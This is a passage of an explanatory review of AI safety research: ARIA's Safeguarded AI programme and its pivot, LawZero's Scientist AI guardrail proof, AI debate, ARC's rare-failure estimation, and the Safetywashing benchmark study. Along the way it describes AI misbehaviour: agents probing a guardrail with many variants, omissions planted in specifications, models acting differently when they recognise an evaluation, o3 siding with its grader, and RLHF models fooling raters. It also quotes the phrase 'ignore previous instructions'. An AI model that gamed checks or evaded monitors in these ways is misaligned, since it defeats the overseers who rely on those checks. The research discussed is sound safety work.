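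Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, replied in January 2025 that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. For instance, the grid model above sets limits on how far demand can move the frequency, without forecasting demand. For viruses, Ammann suggested checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. This would require modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane, but the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

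This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee needs a complete simulation, but it doesn't show that a useful overapproximation exists. If the grid model allowed for disturbances of 0.6 hertz, it would be safer to rely on, but no controller could meet the specification. The virus test might miss a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin that works without any virus entering a cell, and current methods for predicting how proteins bind have no proven limit on their errors.

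Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection, replying that any safety strategy makes assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to hold. They also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while the safety model has to cover every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit. Richens and colleagues proved that one can recover a world model from a capable agent's behaviour, but their bound is too loose to be much use for rare accidents.

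Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which help but require trusting the hardware's manufacturer.

Ammann and Dickson disagree less about where the method applies. Ammann thinks it suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. Dickson expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer without guaranteeing that they never crash. Neither expects a guarantee for most of what people now do with language models.

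In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that a world model does not remove the original problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

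The difficulty does move, which is sometimes an improvement. With a grid, it moves to engineers who have modelled grids for decades. They can dispute each assumption and reuse the model for the next controller. With a chatbot, no comparable group of experts has a comparable model.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that nobody can usefully verify the weights of even a small language model. The proposal mostly avoids this, because it asks for proofs about individual actions or small controllers. He also argues that confining AI to answering questions is unstable, since anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Proofs can't prevent that. A gatekeeper protects people only if everyone with a dangerous model uses one, and a model without a gatekeeper will often be more useful.

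In 2024 he offered to bet up to $10,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have made a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. A lock is a fair test because it is a simple physical object with an obvious purpose. One of the proposal's co-authors was willing to take the bet, but later put the chance of success below 10 per cent because no suitable project had started.

### The original programme

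The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple planned to use frontier AI to do most of the work:

1. Models of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change.
2. A more powerful model, possibly far beyond human ability, goes through further training that turns it into a controller that is easy to verify.
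3. Another powerful model searches for a certificate that the controller's risk of causing harm is below the agreed limit in every situation the world model allows.
4. A small verified program checks the certificate, and the controller goes into use only if it passes.

The most powerful models would therefore be used only on tasks where a simple program could check the result. ARIA set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. The work was to take place under tight security because it could also help people misuse AI. Other teams would build the modelling language and proof checker, or apply the whole system to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

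Dalrymple also considered how to win over companies and countries that would rather not use a gatekeeper, and modelled their choice as a game. If the gatekeeper approach could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years, and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI, then agreeing to use it could be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by breaking the agreement alone. These thresholds depend on a simplified model's assumptions, but they show how much the plan relied on having time. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies that such an agreement was worth making.

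### The change of course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main machine learning phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because general-purpose models would probably gain many of the same abilities "soon by default". He had told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

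ARIA then dropped the next round of applications to physical systems. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, these projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The case for this had depended on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous models openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out. Projects already under way could finish, including one by the start-up HASH, which had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of drug supply chains.

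Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a technical and a political reason for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million went to tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people audit them. International agreement on gatekeepers in time to matter had also become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. She doesn't explain why agreement had become less likely, but the two reasons are connected, because faster progress leaves less time to negotiate and means that whoever holds back gives up more.

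The first target is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that software is unusually well suited to proofs. An attacker who can only send data to a program succeeds by making it do something its designers didn't intend, so a proof that the program always behaves as specified rules out such attacks. The world model from the original proposal then only has to describe the computer and what an attacker can send it. DARPA's verified helicopter had shown that this could work, but at great expense.

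The argument does not cover attacks through stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers or physical leaks from the hardware. ARIA cites estimates that attacks using only code account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime. It also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may miss real attacks, so it plans to pay a separate team to attack the results. Three to six teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for the attack and one for review. Each team can spend up to about £200,000 per cycle on computing.

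ARIA planned to start the projects in September 2026. In early December, it was accepting further applications and still wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months". The programme ends in 2027 and has published no red-team results that could show whether the approach works.

### Labour, time and aims

Dalrymple's forecast about general-purpose models was correct for proofs. The May call cited a benchmark on which such models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for every program in VeriContest, a different Rust benchmark. Spending £18 million on a specialised proof-writing model would probably have been a waste.

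The evidence is much weaker for world models, which the cancelled phase was also supposed to help build. In Xu and colleagues' study, many of the language models' statistical programs ran but described the data wrongly. A proof checker can't catch such errors because it takes the world model as given. So scaled-up models have done most of the work on the part of the plan that machines can check, but much less of the world modelling, which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubted.

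Cybersecurity is a sensible choice under these conditions because it needs the least modelling of the physical world and is useful without an international agreement. A verified firewall would help even if every AI company ignored it. But such a firewall only protects one system from attack, whereas the original gatekeeper was meant to control any action a powerful AI could take. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme currently has no plan to put frontier AI in general behind gatekeepers.

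The new plan also relies more on AI models being trustworthy. A checker can reject a bad proof, whoever wrote it, but it can't detect whether an agent that helped write the specification left something out on purpose, and human reviewers may miss the omission among thousands of lines. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions. She writes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she is unsure whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

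## Scientist AI and the attempt to build a safe predictor

An AI system that vets other systems' actions is hard to rely on if it may have aims of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, wants to build a vetting system that has no aims. In June 2025 he launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to develop it. LawZero started with US$30 million, as Hemmadi reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million more, according to LawZero (2026).

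Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that current training produces unwanted goals, first by having models imitate people, who want things like self-preservation, and then by rewarding whatever answers people approve of. Scientist AI would instead only explain data and estimate probabilities. They want it to help human scientists, to act as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, and to help researchers build more powerful AI safely.

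### Keeping every theory

Bengio explained the reasoning in an early talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, using the example of a robot that has to choose between two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen equally well. On the first theory, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. On the second, going left leads to cake and going right leads to nothing. If the robot settles on one theory at random, it has a 25 per cent chance of killing people, because half the time it will pick the second theory and go left, and that theory will be wrong in half of those cases. If it keeps both theories, it goes right, because neither predicts that going right will kill anyone.

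The simplest guardrail applies the same idea to any proposed action *a* in a situation *x*. Given the data *D*, it blocks the action if

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,a,D)>\text{threshold}$$

Computing this probability requires averaging over every theory that might explain the data, and Markov chain methods tend to get stuck when the good theories are far apart. Bengio argues that good theories follow patterns, which a neural network can use to find others. For example, if three good theories sit at three corners of a rectangle, the network can guess that there may be another at the fourth.

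### Amortised inference

Amortised inference trains a network to output the posterior directly. Training is expensive, but each later question takes only a quick calculation, so the cost is spread over all the questions. For a single theory θ, the prior times the likelihood, *P*(θ)*P*(*D*|θ), is fairly easy to calculate. The hard part is the sum over all theories that turns these products into probabilities. One method avoids the sum by training a network *q* and a single number *Z* to minimise

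$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,q(\theta)}{P(\theta)\,P(D\mid\theta)}\right)^2$$

on many sampled theories. This is zero for every theory only if *q* is the exact posterior. For the bag of coins after five heads, the product is 0.1 for the two-headed coin and 0.028 for a fair one. If the network starts with *q* = 0.5 for each and *Z* = 0.2, the error is zero for the two-headed coin but about 1.6 for the fair one. Both errors vanish only when *q* is 0.78 and 0.22 and *Z* is 0.128.

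In 2022, Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues used a related method to sample causal graphs. With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior, and the network's estimates were close to it. The same check is impossible with 20 variables, which allow more than 10⁷² graphs.

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation makes training more likely to get close to it. If so, this would be a principled method that gains from scaling. But training may not find that solution. A network that never proposes a particular theory gets no direct signal about how probable that theory is. More computation also can't correct a bad prior or supply missing data. When Izmailov and colleagues sampled a nearly exact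 posterior over a network's parameters, it did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. That result may not carry over to Scientist AI, whose posterior is over theories written in words and code, but it suggests that getting closer to the posterior doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the part of the system that estimates probabilities. Before training, an automatic process would rewrite all the text as statements that are true or false. It would state direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and record almost everything else as something a particular source said on a particular date. For example, a Flat Earth Society page about the Earth accelerating upwards would become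 the true statement that the society made this claim in 2025.

Suppose a laboratory's tests make it 90 per cent likely that a compound is toxic. Its manufacturer calls products safe 95 per cent of the time when they are safe and 80 per cent when they aren't. The Predictor should give a probability of 0.9 to "the compound is toxic" and 0.82 to "the manufacturer will say it is safe". If the manufacturer says it is safe, the probability of toxicity falls only to 0.88. A guardrail must be based on the probability of toxicity, but a model that imitates text learns mainly to produce the manufacturer's sentence.

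Outside science, the training data may contain hardly any plain facts, so the Predictor might never learn what "X is true" means there. To address this, Bengio and colleagues add a second network, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that could account for the data. Whenever someone asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements. The more X helps explain who said what, the better the Predictor becomes at judging whether X is true. They expect facts to be favored over other explanations because one fact can account for many claims in many languages, but they treat this as a premise to test. Widely shared mistakes look like the hardest cases, since "most experts believed X" may explain the texts better than X does. Bengio and colleagues also say the Predictor is not guaranteed to converge on the truth about moral questions.

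### No reward for the effects of an answer

The central condition is consequence invariance, which means that training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects.

Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing if the published forecast is low, because customers stay calm, and a 95 per cent chance if the forecast is high, because they rush to withdraw their money. A developer who publishes such forecasts and then trains the system on their accuracy rewards it for making the world easier to predict, whether or not the outcome is good. Under the condition, each training run uses a fixed dataset. Developers may record what happened after a forecast and include it in the data for a later model, but they may not use it to choose between versions of the current one.

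The Predictor treats publishing a forecast *q* as an intervention, in Pearl's sense, and a consistent forecast satisfies

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

where *Q* is the Predictor's probability for the answer *y*. Both 0.02 and 0.95 satisfy this. The choice between them falls to the scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor that has to follow written criteria open to audit, such as preferring the safer forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a way to handle such cases when the risk of harm is a range instead of a number: the guardrail judges by the top of the range, and then releases the answer, abstains or defers.

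Bengio and colleagues also define the condition mathematically. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping their labels must make no difference to training. In their example, the Predictor's forecasts can nudge a number as it drifts left or right. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because its nudges at any point must mirror those at the opposite point. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

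Developers can check their code for explicit rewards, but it will be harder to avoid selecting for consequences over several generations of a product. If a company abandons designs because their answers displeased customers, it is selecting for the consequences of those answers, even if no single training run does.

### What counts as dangerous

The designers choose a harmful event *H*, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares the log-odds of *H* with and without it:

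$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

Both probabilities come from the Predictor, and the guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a limit α. If an answer would raise the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, Δ is 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 1 withholds it.

Answers that are each acceptable can together create an unacceptable risk. If the increases added up, 100 answers that each raised the log-odds of *H* by 0.05 would multiply its odds by about 150. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail on, using it raises the log-odds of *H* by more than that limit compared with never answering. They measure this increase using the exact posterior, so even a severe hazard doesn't make a Predictor dangerous under this definition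 if the training data gave no sign of it.

### How the bound works

Training starts from a random network, and its random steps could in principle end at a dangerous one. The proof sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that it compares networks that are about equally accurate. It uses two numbers:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, before training.
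- *C* is the most by which training multiplies that share within any band.

If *B* stands for a band, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is

$$\sum_B P(B)\,P(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\ \le\ \sum_B P(B)\,C R\ =\ CR$$

since the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes them at most 1,000 times more common, the risk is at most one in a million. If training makes them a billion times more common, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out.

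The algebra is trivial, and everything depends on *C* and *R*, which the researchers say nobody can directly compute in practice. They argue that *C* should be small because training never rewards harmful effects, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

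$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the calculation treats the errors as independent. A Predictor that had learned one false idea, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might make nearly all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in 100 had learned that idea, *R* would be about 0.01.

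An appendix replaces *CR* with a more detailed bound for each band:

$$\exp\big(K+K^{\mu}+\ln N-d\,\Psi\big)$$

*K* measures how well the signals available to training, such as gradients, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. *K*^μ measures how strongly the random starting networks are biased towards danger, and *N* counts the patterns of error that would lead to the harm. The number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, *d*, is enormous, so the last term dominates unless Ψ is tiny. Ψ is large when harmful patterns are unusual among Predictors with the same loss. The researchers note that it can fall sharply if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, and a single false idea about flattery could well lie in such a direction.

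A simpler result doesn't depend on *C* being small. If a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe, and the Predictor is close enough to that posterior, the real system will be safe too. The result doesn't cover a Predictor that is less accurate than this, which is the kind people could actually build.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the result as an extremely small chance of producing a dangerous system, under clearly stated conditions. It also says that the argument is "not an absolute guarantee" and doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on the Predictor. This describes the scope fairly, but nobody has quantified the "extremely small" chance.

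### Which assumptions can anyone test?

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The rewriting process separates claims from facts correctly | People can check samples |
| Nobody chose the data or the prior to steer the posterior | No general test, and the argument leaves such attacks out |
| One of the theories the system can express is correct | None |
| The Predictor understands "X is true" as intended | Compare its answers across paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and "X" with "someone said X" |
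| Training comes close to the exact posterior | Direct comparison, but only on problems small enough to compute it |
| No training signal depends on an answer's effects | Audit the code for explicit signals; the mathematical version is hard to test |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band (*R* is small) | A search that finds many would refute it, but finding none wouldn't confirm it |
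| Training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors (*C* is small) | Partial: see whether gradients and similar signals predict which of several equally accurate Predictors are dangerous |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment | Needs checking for each harm and each use |

The rarity of dangerous Predictors is especially hard to test among low-loss networks, the kind training produces. A randomly drawn network is almost never as accurate as a trained one, so random sampling reveals almost nothing about low-loss networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

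### Could goals appear anyway?

Many safety researchers expect any sufficiently capable system to seek resources and protect itself, because doing so helps with almost any goal, including accurate prediction. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never gives a Predictor credit for changing the world, and that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a plan. This removes one known source of trouble, since the Predictor would not be trained with reinforcement learning, during which OpenAI's o3 came to side more with its grader.

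A network might still develop an internal planner that nobody rewarded. The researchers reply that a planner would either appear in the Explainer's reasoning, which people can read, or have to make coordinated errors, which are supposedly rare. The Explainer's statements feed into the final probability, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the training loss. But the researchers concede that a network may represent beliefs that it can't express in words. This is part of the open problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has, and not just what a person would say.

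### The Predictor inside a larger system

A forecaster can't run experiments or use tools. Bengio and colleagues give those jobs to the scaffold, and accept that the whole system may then be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. Hatfield-Dodds made the same point about question-answering tools in general. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch but first queries the Predictor about the risks. *AI Safety* supports the approach, but recommends independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor.

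The theorem doesn't address a problem that arises when the Predictor is used as a guardrail on another AI. The safety argument relies on harmful errors being too scattered to line up by chance, but an agent trying to get its actions approved can search for them. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful proposal in 1,000. An agent that submits 1,000 different versions has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. This can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden goal, because the agent is the one finding and exploiting the errors. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions to future work, though they expect some protection from the rewriting stage, which turns "ignore previous instructions" into a record that someone wrote those words.

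*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail weaker than the system it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal accepted that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the AI it oversees. But the critics question why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all if a trustworthy one of similar ability and cost is available.

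One answer is that other companies will build agents regardless, and their customers may want a check built by someone else. Checking an action can also be much easier than thinking of it, as with proofs. A guardrail less capable than the agent could therefore be useful for actions whose effects are easy to see, such as deleting a database. It would be less useful for a long conversation in which the agent slowly manipulates someone, or for code with a flaw too subtle for it to detect. A guardrail that blocks everything it can't assess would avoid those risks, but it would also block much of the work that makes a more capable agent useful.

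### Can anyone train it?

The 2026 design rules out starting from an existing language model, the easiest way to get a capable Predictor, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero would need to train its own from scratch. Bengio and colleagues say that it could match the predictive abilities of ordinary language models with the same architecture, data and computation, but they haven't shown this in practice. They also specify what the rewriting process must achieve without providing an algorithm for it. Applying the process to a large part of the web would presumably require language models, and their mistakes about what counts as a fact would end up in the training data.

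There is very little experimental evidence so far, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments. The only experiment on LawZero's *Research* page in November 2026 tested whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations. They often could, but none was a Scientist AI, and the page listed no trained Scientist AI of any size. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an ordinary language model with their objective and rewritten data, which wouldn't satisfy the safety argument but could show whether the method makes a model more honest. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini.

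## How researchers argue about which safety methods to back

LawZero had not yet announced a trained Scientist AI when Canada and Germany agreed to fund it. Funders of safety research often have no system to test, so they rely on general arguments about which kinds of research will still matter when AI is far more capable.

### Safety that improves with compute

Sutton argued that methods that can use more computation eventually outperform the others. *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) extends this to safety, arguing that a good safety method should improve as people use more computation on it. Scientist AI would qualify if its estimates approach the posterior as it computes for longer. A contest would also qualify if one team of models tried to get past safeguards run by another, because a longer contest gives a better estimate of how likely a real attempt is to succeed.

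A reader objected that reinforcement learning from human feedback also improves with compute, because larger reward models withstand more optimisation before their scores become misleading. That's true, but the post's standard also requires a procedure to be safe in the limit, when it has all the computation and data it can use. At that point, training on human feedback produces a model that gets the highest possible ratings, if necessary by fooling the people who give them.

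Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute uses the idea of a limit to divide the work between theory and experiment. Theorists work out what a procedure would produce given enough resources and some simplifying assumptions. Experimenters check whether real training comes close to that result and whether the assumptions are reasonable. Under this approach, theorists study procedures that developers already use or could adopt, whereas earlier theorists often began with an ideal agent and asked what it would be like.

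### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI proposed a training procedure in which two copies of a model take turns arguing for different answers to a question. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that people could supervise models that know more than they do.

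Suppose one of the two copies gives the total of a million payments as £5 billion and the other disputes it. The first must then give a total for each half of the list, and its opponent chooses which half to dispute. After 20 rounds of halving, only a single payment is in dispute, and the judge checks it against one invoice. If the original total was wrong, at least one of the two subtotals must be wrong at every stage, so an honest opponent can always dispute a wrong subtotal until it reaches a wrong payment.

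The 2018 paper generalised this with a result from complexity theory. Let *H* be the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on a question *q* after *n* statements. With perfect play, the debater who answers "yes" wins exactly when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\ H(q,x_1,\dots,x_n)=1$$

The first debater has a winning strategy if it can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the opponent replies, turn after turn, in a way that ends with the judge's approval. A debate with one statement covers the class NP, which contains questions whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies the right evidence. A debate with many turns covers PSPACE, which is almost certainly much larger and includes questions that would take exponentially long to work out directly. A judge who can only make quick checks could therefore, in principle, get reliable answers to very hard questions.

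The theorem assumes perfect debaters, who may need unlimited computation, and a judge who makes no mistake on the final check. In the payments example, an honest debater can find the wrong half by adding it up. Beth Barnes and Christiano described a harder case in 2020. A dishonest debater presents an argument with many plausible steps, and the honest one knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If the argument has 100 independent steps and each looks 99 per cent likely to be right, a challenge to any one step will probably fail, even though the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right.

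Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since tried to address these problems. In 2023 they designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more. Their 2025 version, prover–estimator debate, deals with long arguments. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The first model then picks one of these claims and labels its probability too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The proof assumes that true answers have arguments whose conclusions still hold if these probabilities change slightly. The 100-step argument above does not meet this condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99 per cent changes the conclusion from certain to unlikely.

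Experiments moderately support debate. In the 2018 paper, a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit was right 59.4 per cent of the time, rising to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short written arguments on both sides didn't help people answer reading questions. The next year, Julian Michael and colleagues had people judge longer debates about stories they hadn't read. These judges were right 84 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate.

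In most of these studies, the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't seen. Safety researchers care more about judges who have all the information but can't follow the reasoning. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak models as judges and found mixed results on mathematics and logic, where debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone. If longer debates between stronger models still don't help on such questions, that would be good evidence against the idea that debate can use more compute to improve safety.

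### Explanations on a budget

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing this, but the model will do it about ten times if it answers ten billion prompts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate such risks from the model's parameters.

A full proof would be far too long, so ARC accepts incomplete explanations and treats quantities as independent until the explanation includes a connection between them. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, the first estimate is that both fail once in a million. Adding to the explanation that the same trick disables both raises the estimate to as much as one in 1,000. *The Sweet Lesson* quotes a 2025 account by David Matolcsi, in which the explanation-finding algorithm would get a fixed compute budget and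 build its explanation bit by bit. A score would reflect how important each thing is to explain, so nobody would have to decide in advance what needs explaining.

The evidence so far comes only from small models. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Understanding how a network worked allowed shorter proofs, but small, patternless errors added up and weakened the results. Also in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs. A method based on the distribution of a model's activations did better than random testing but worse than choosing test inputs more cleverly. ARC's plan would look much worse if the computation needed to beat testing turned out to grow faster than the models do.

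### When tests are not like the real thing

Better sampling can find a rare failure, but it won't help if a model behaves well because it is being tested. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that this problem makes a theory of how AI systems think indispensable. He compares it to choosing a dictator. A country could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Likewise, no laboratory test reproduces the situation of an AI that could overpower its developers. Only a theory could connect its behavior in tests to its behavior in that situation, and the theory would have to work the first time.

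Recent evidence supports part of this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One network turns the model's activations into a written description, another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. In some tests, the descriptions showed that Claude took the situation to be an evaluation, although it never said so. The researchers corroborated these cases with other methods.

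However, the tool is itself a heuristic. Its training requires only that the second network can use the descriptions, not that they are true. This partly undercuts Soares's argument, because researchers found a serious weakness in their tests without a theory of cognition.

Soares's argument also applies to theories. He points out that Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries but would still fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. A safety theorem that nobody can test under the conditions that matter has the same problem, because any of its assumptions may be false there. Soares mainly recommends stopping and finding another route, such as uploading human minds, with "make AI a science again" as a fallback. He doesn't conclude that funders should simply pay for more theory, because he thinks that understanding AI well enough to direct it would first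 make it more powerful, and that regulators couldn't tell real solutions from fake ones.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, expects the opposite. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicts that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, and doubts that a safety method that shows no sign of working today will work later. Barak would therefore want to see a new method help with current models before committing much to it, while Soares would put little weight on that result. One commenter on Soares's post sided with experiment, citing the Wright brothers. The brothers found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, made their own measurements, and solved the problem of control once their gliders flew well enough to study it.

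If researchers repeatedly predicted, from tests alone, how each new generation of models would behave when the stakes appeared real, that would be evidence against Soares's view. He could reply that none of those models had a chance to take over. That may be right, but then his strongest claim cannot be checked before a model has that chance, so it is of limited use in choosing between two grants.

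### Problems that scaling does not fix

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worry that money spent on a safety problem is mostly wasted if larger models will solve it anyway. They also point out that companies can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores on a common scale. They used the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models as a single capability score. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent the reverse.

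| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
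| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

Small differences in definition mattered a lot. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and what happened. It is the sum of two parts:

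$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence. Take one model that is right 95 per cent of the time and says so, and another that is right 60 per cent of the time and says so. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, so the first looks five times better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy. A measure using only the calibration part had one of 20.1 per cent.

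Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to what scaling will fix. People had given similar reasons for studying two kinds of hard image, but performance on naturally confusing photographs correlated with ordinary accuracy at 97.9 per cent, while resistance to deliberately altered pixels correlated with it at −41.8 per cent. They call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but they use the term to mean long chains of informal reasoning, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to theorems. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, recommends leaving properties that correlate with capability to capabilities researchers.

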